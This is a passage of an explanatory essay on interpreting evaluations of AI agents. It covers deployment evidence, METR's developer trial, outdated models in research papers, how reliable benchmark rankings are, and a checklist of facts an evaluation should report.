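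Papers can also report what happened after launch without claiming that the system caused it. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) compares 1,508 customer-service sessions handled by a new agent with 1,508 from an older system. Reviewers judged 89.52% of the agent's sessions accurate and 79.00% of the older system's. The gap is far too large to be sampling error, but customers reached the two systems by different routes and may have asked different things. The paper therefore calls the result "descriptive operational evidence". *MAS4BE* (2026) describes a simulation that advised a sales planner. After the planner moved about 15 daily contacts to a group of merchants that the simulation had flagged, the group's rate of first purchases rose from 0.09% to 0.14%. The paper presents this as "deployment experience, not evidence of effect".

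### Reading too much into a result, in both directions

People can use the same study to exaggerate what agents do or to dismiss them. METR has described how it tried to prevent this when it published its first trial with experienced developers. Its staff thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". The slowdown might not hold for other work or later models, and its confidence interval came close to zero. They considered playing down the slowdown and emphasising the gap between the expected and actual effects of AI.

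METR's researchers decided not to hide the slowdown because it was a real, measured effect. Many of them believed that AI was advancing quickly, and hiding an awkward result could have misled people if that belief was wrong. They expected many readers to see only the main graph, so they put the slowdown in its title and added as much context as they could, including the developers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of people and tasks.

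An earlier METR paper reported a trend in how long a task AI agents can complete. Many readers took the trend to cover all kinds of work, although METR was confident only about software tasks that a program can score. METR discussed this limit at length in the paper but later wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post.

One of the 16 developers in the trial also warned against overgeneralising. The developer wrote in July 2025 that models had improved so much since February that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. The developer had withheld from the trial some tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and the same behaviour later distorted METR's second trial. Someone else in the discussion argued instead that AI probably slows down all but the least competent programmers.

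The trial studied 16 people on mature projects, so it can't show that AI slows most programmers. But the developer's sense of working faster with newer models is also weak evidence, because the trial found that such impressions can be badly wrong. The developer acknowledged this and said it made them less confident.

Testing old models also leads readers to underestimate AI. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, with or without agents. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the leading model on Epoch AI's capability index at the time of the evaluation. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on that index.

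The size of this lag is uncertain, because most papers don't give the date of the evaluation. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median lag was only 3.52 points. They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but could not confirm that they did. They didn't rerun any evaluations, so they can't say how many of the reported failures a newer model would have avoided.

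### Buyers and rankings

Critics argue that benchmark scores mislead buyers of AI systems. *More than Marketing?* (2024), based on interviews with practitioners, finds that benchmarks can show relative progress, but most offer little help with decisions about practical use. A score of 80 is better than 70, but neither shows whether a system is good enough for a particular job. In a related finding, 63% of the 27 AI product companies surveyed by Lu and colleagues had little confidence that a model update improved their product.

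Defenders reply that benchmarks exist to compare systems, an argument that *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) attributes to the researcher Moritz Hardt. When researchers recreated the test sets of two image benchmarks, including ImageNet, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly concludes that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about error rates.

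*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that uses real requests to scientific agents, shows the same difference between rankings and absolute scores. Its three AI judges ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order, but they disagreed on how many of nine models reached a score of 8. By two judges' scores, two models did, and by the third's, none did. A laboratory could use the ranking to choose between the models, but it would not know whether the best one was good enough.

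Rankings of agents are less reliable than rankings of the older image models. According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, rankings are stable only when all the models were trained on the same data, which is not true of commercial agents. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both ask models to score software vulnerabilities. The benchmarks agreed on the order of only about 29 of the 45 possible pairs of models, when chance would give about 22. The disagreements coincided with different rules for extracting and scoring answers. The choice of simulated user can have a similar effect. Tannenbaum cites a sales benchmark on which the models' scores with two different simulated customers had a correlation of only 0.24.

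A benchmark score can support the limited claim that one agent did better than another on a given test with given scoring rules. It doesn't justify a company advertising the score as the share of a job its agent can do. A buyer also needs to know whether to use any agent at all, and a ranking can't settle that, because the highest-ranked agent for handling refunds could still pay the wrong customers.

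### Facts to report

Readers often lack the details they need to judge a claim. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of full papers stated when the evaluation took place. Among full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends that authors also explain why their evidence doesn't yet support a stronger claim.

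To place an evaluation of an agent, a reader needs to know:

- the model version, scaffold, settings, budget and dates
- where the tasks came from, and which ones the researchers left out
- whether the agent's actions affected anything outside the test
- who used the agent, what they had at stake, and how much they helped it
- who or what graded the work, and whether the grader knew which system had done it
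- what the researchers compared the agent with, and how they assigned cases
- what counts as one independent case, and how many there were

Who grades an agent can affect its scores even when the agent's setting stays the same. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed agent that improved, but its scores did not show the improvement because the mix of human reviewers had changed.

Most of these facts fit into a few sentences. The lamp shop could write: "In October 2026, we gave versions 2 and 3 of our refund agent the same 200 requests, which our engineers had adapted from old tickets. Each version tried each request once, in a sandbox with no customer. A program that checked the order database passed 150 of version 2's attempts and 160 of version 3's." The model, scaffold and budget could go in a note. To claim that version 3 also saves staff time, the shop would have to report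 how long its staff spend checking the refunds.
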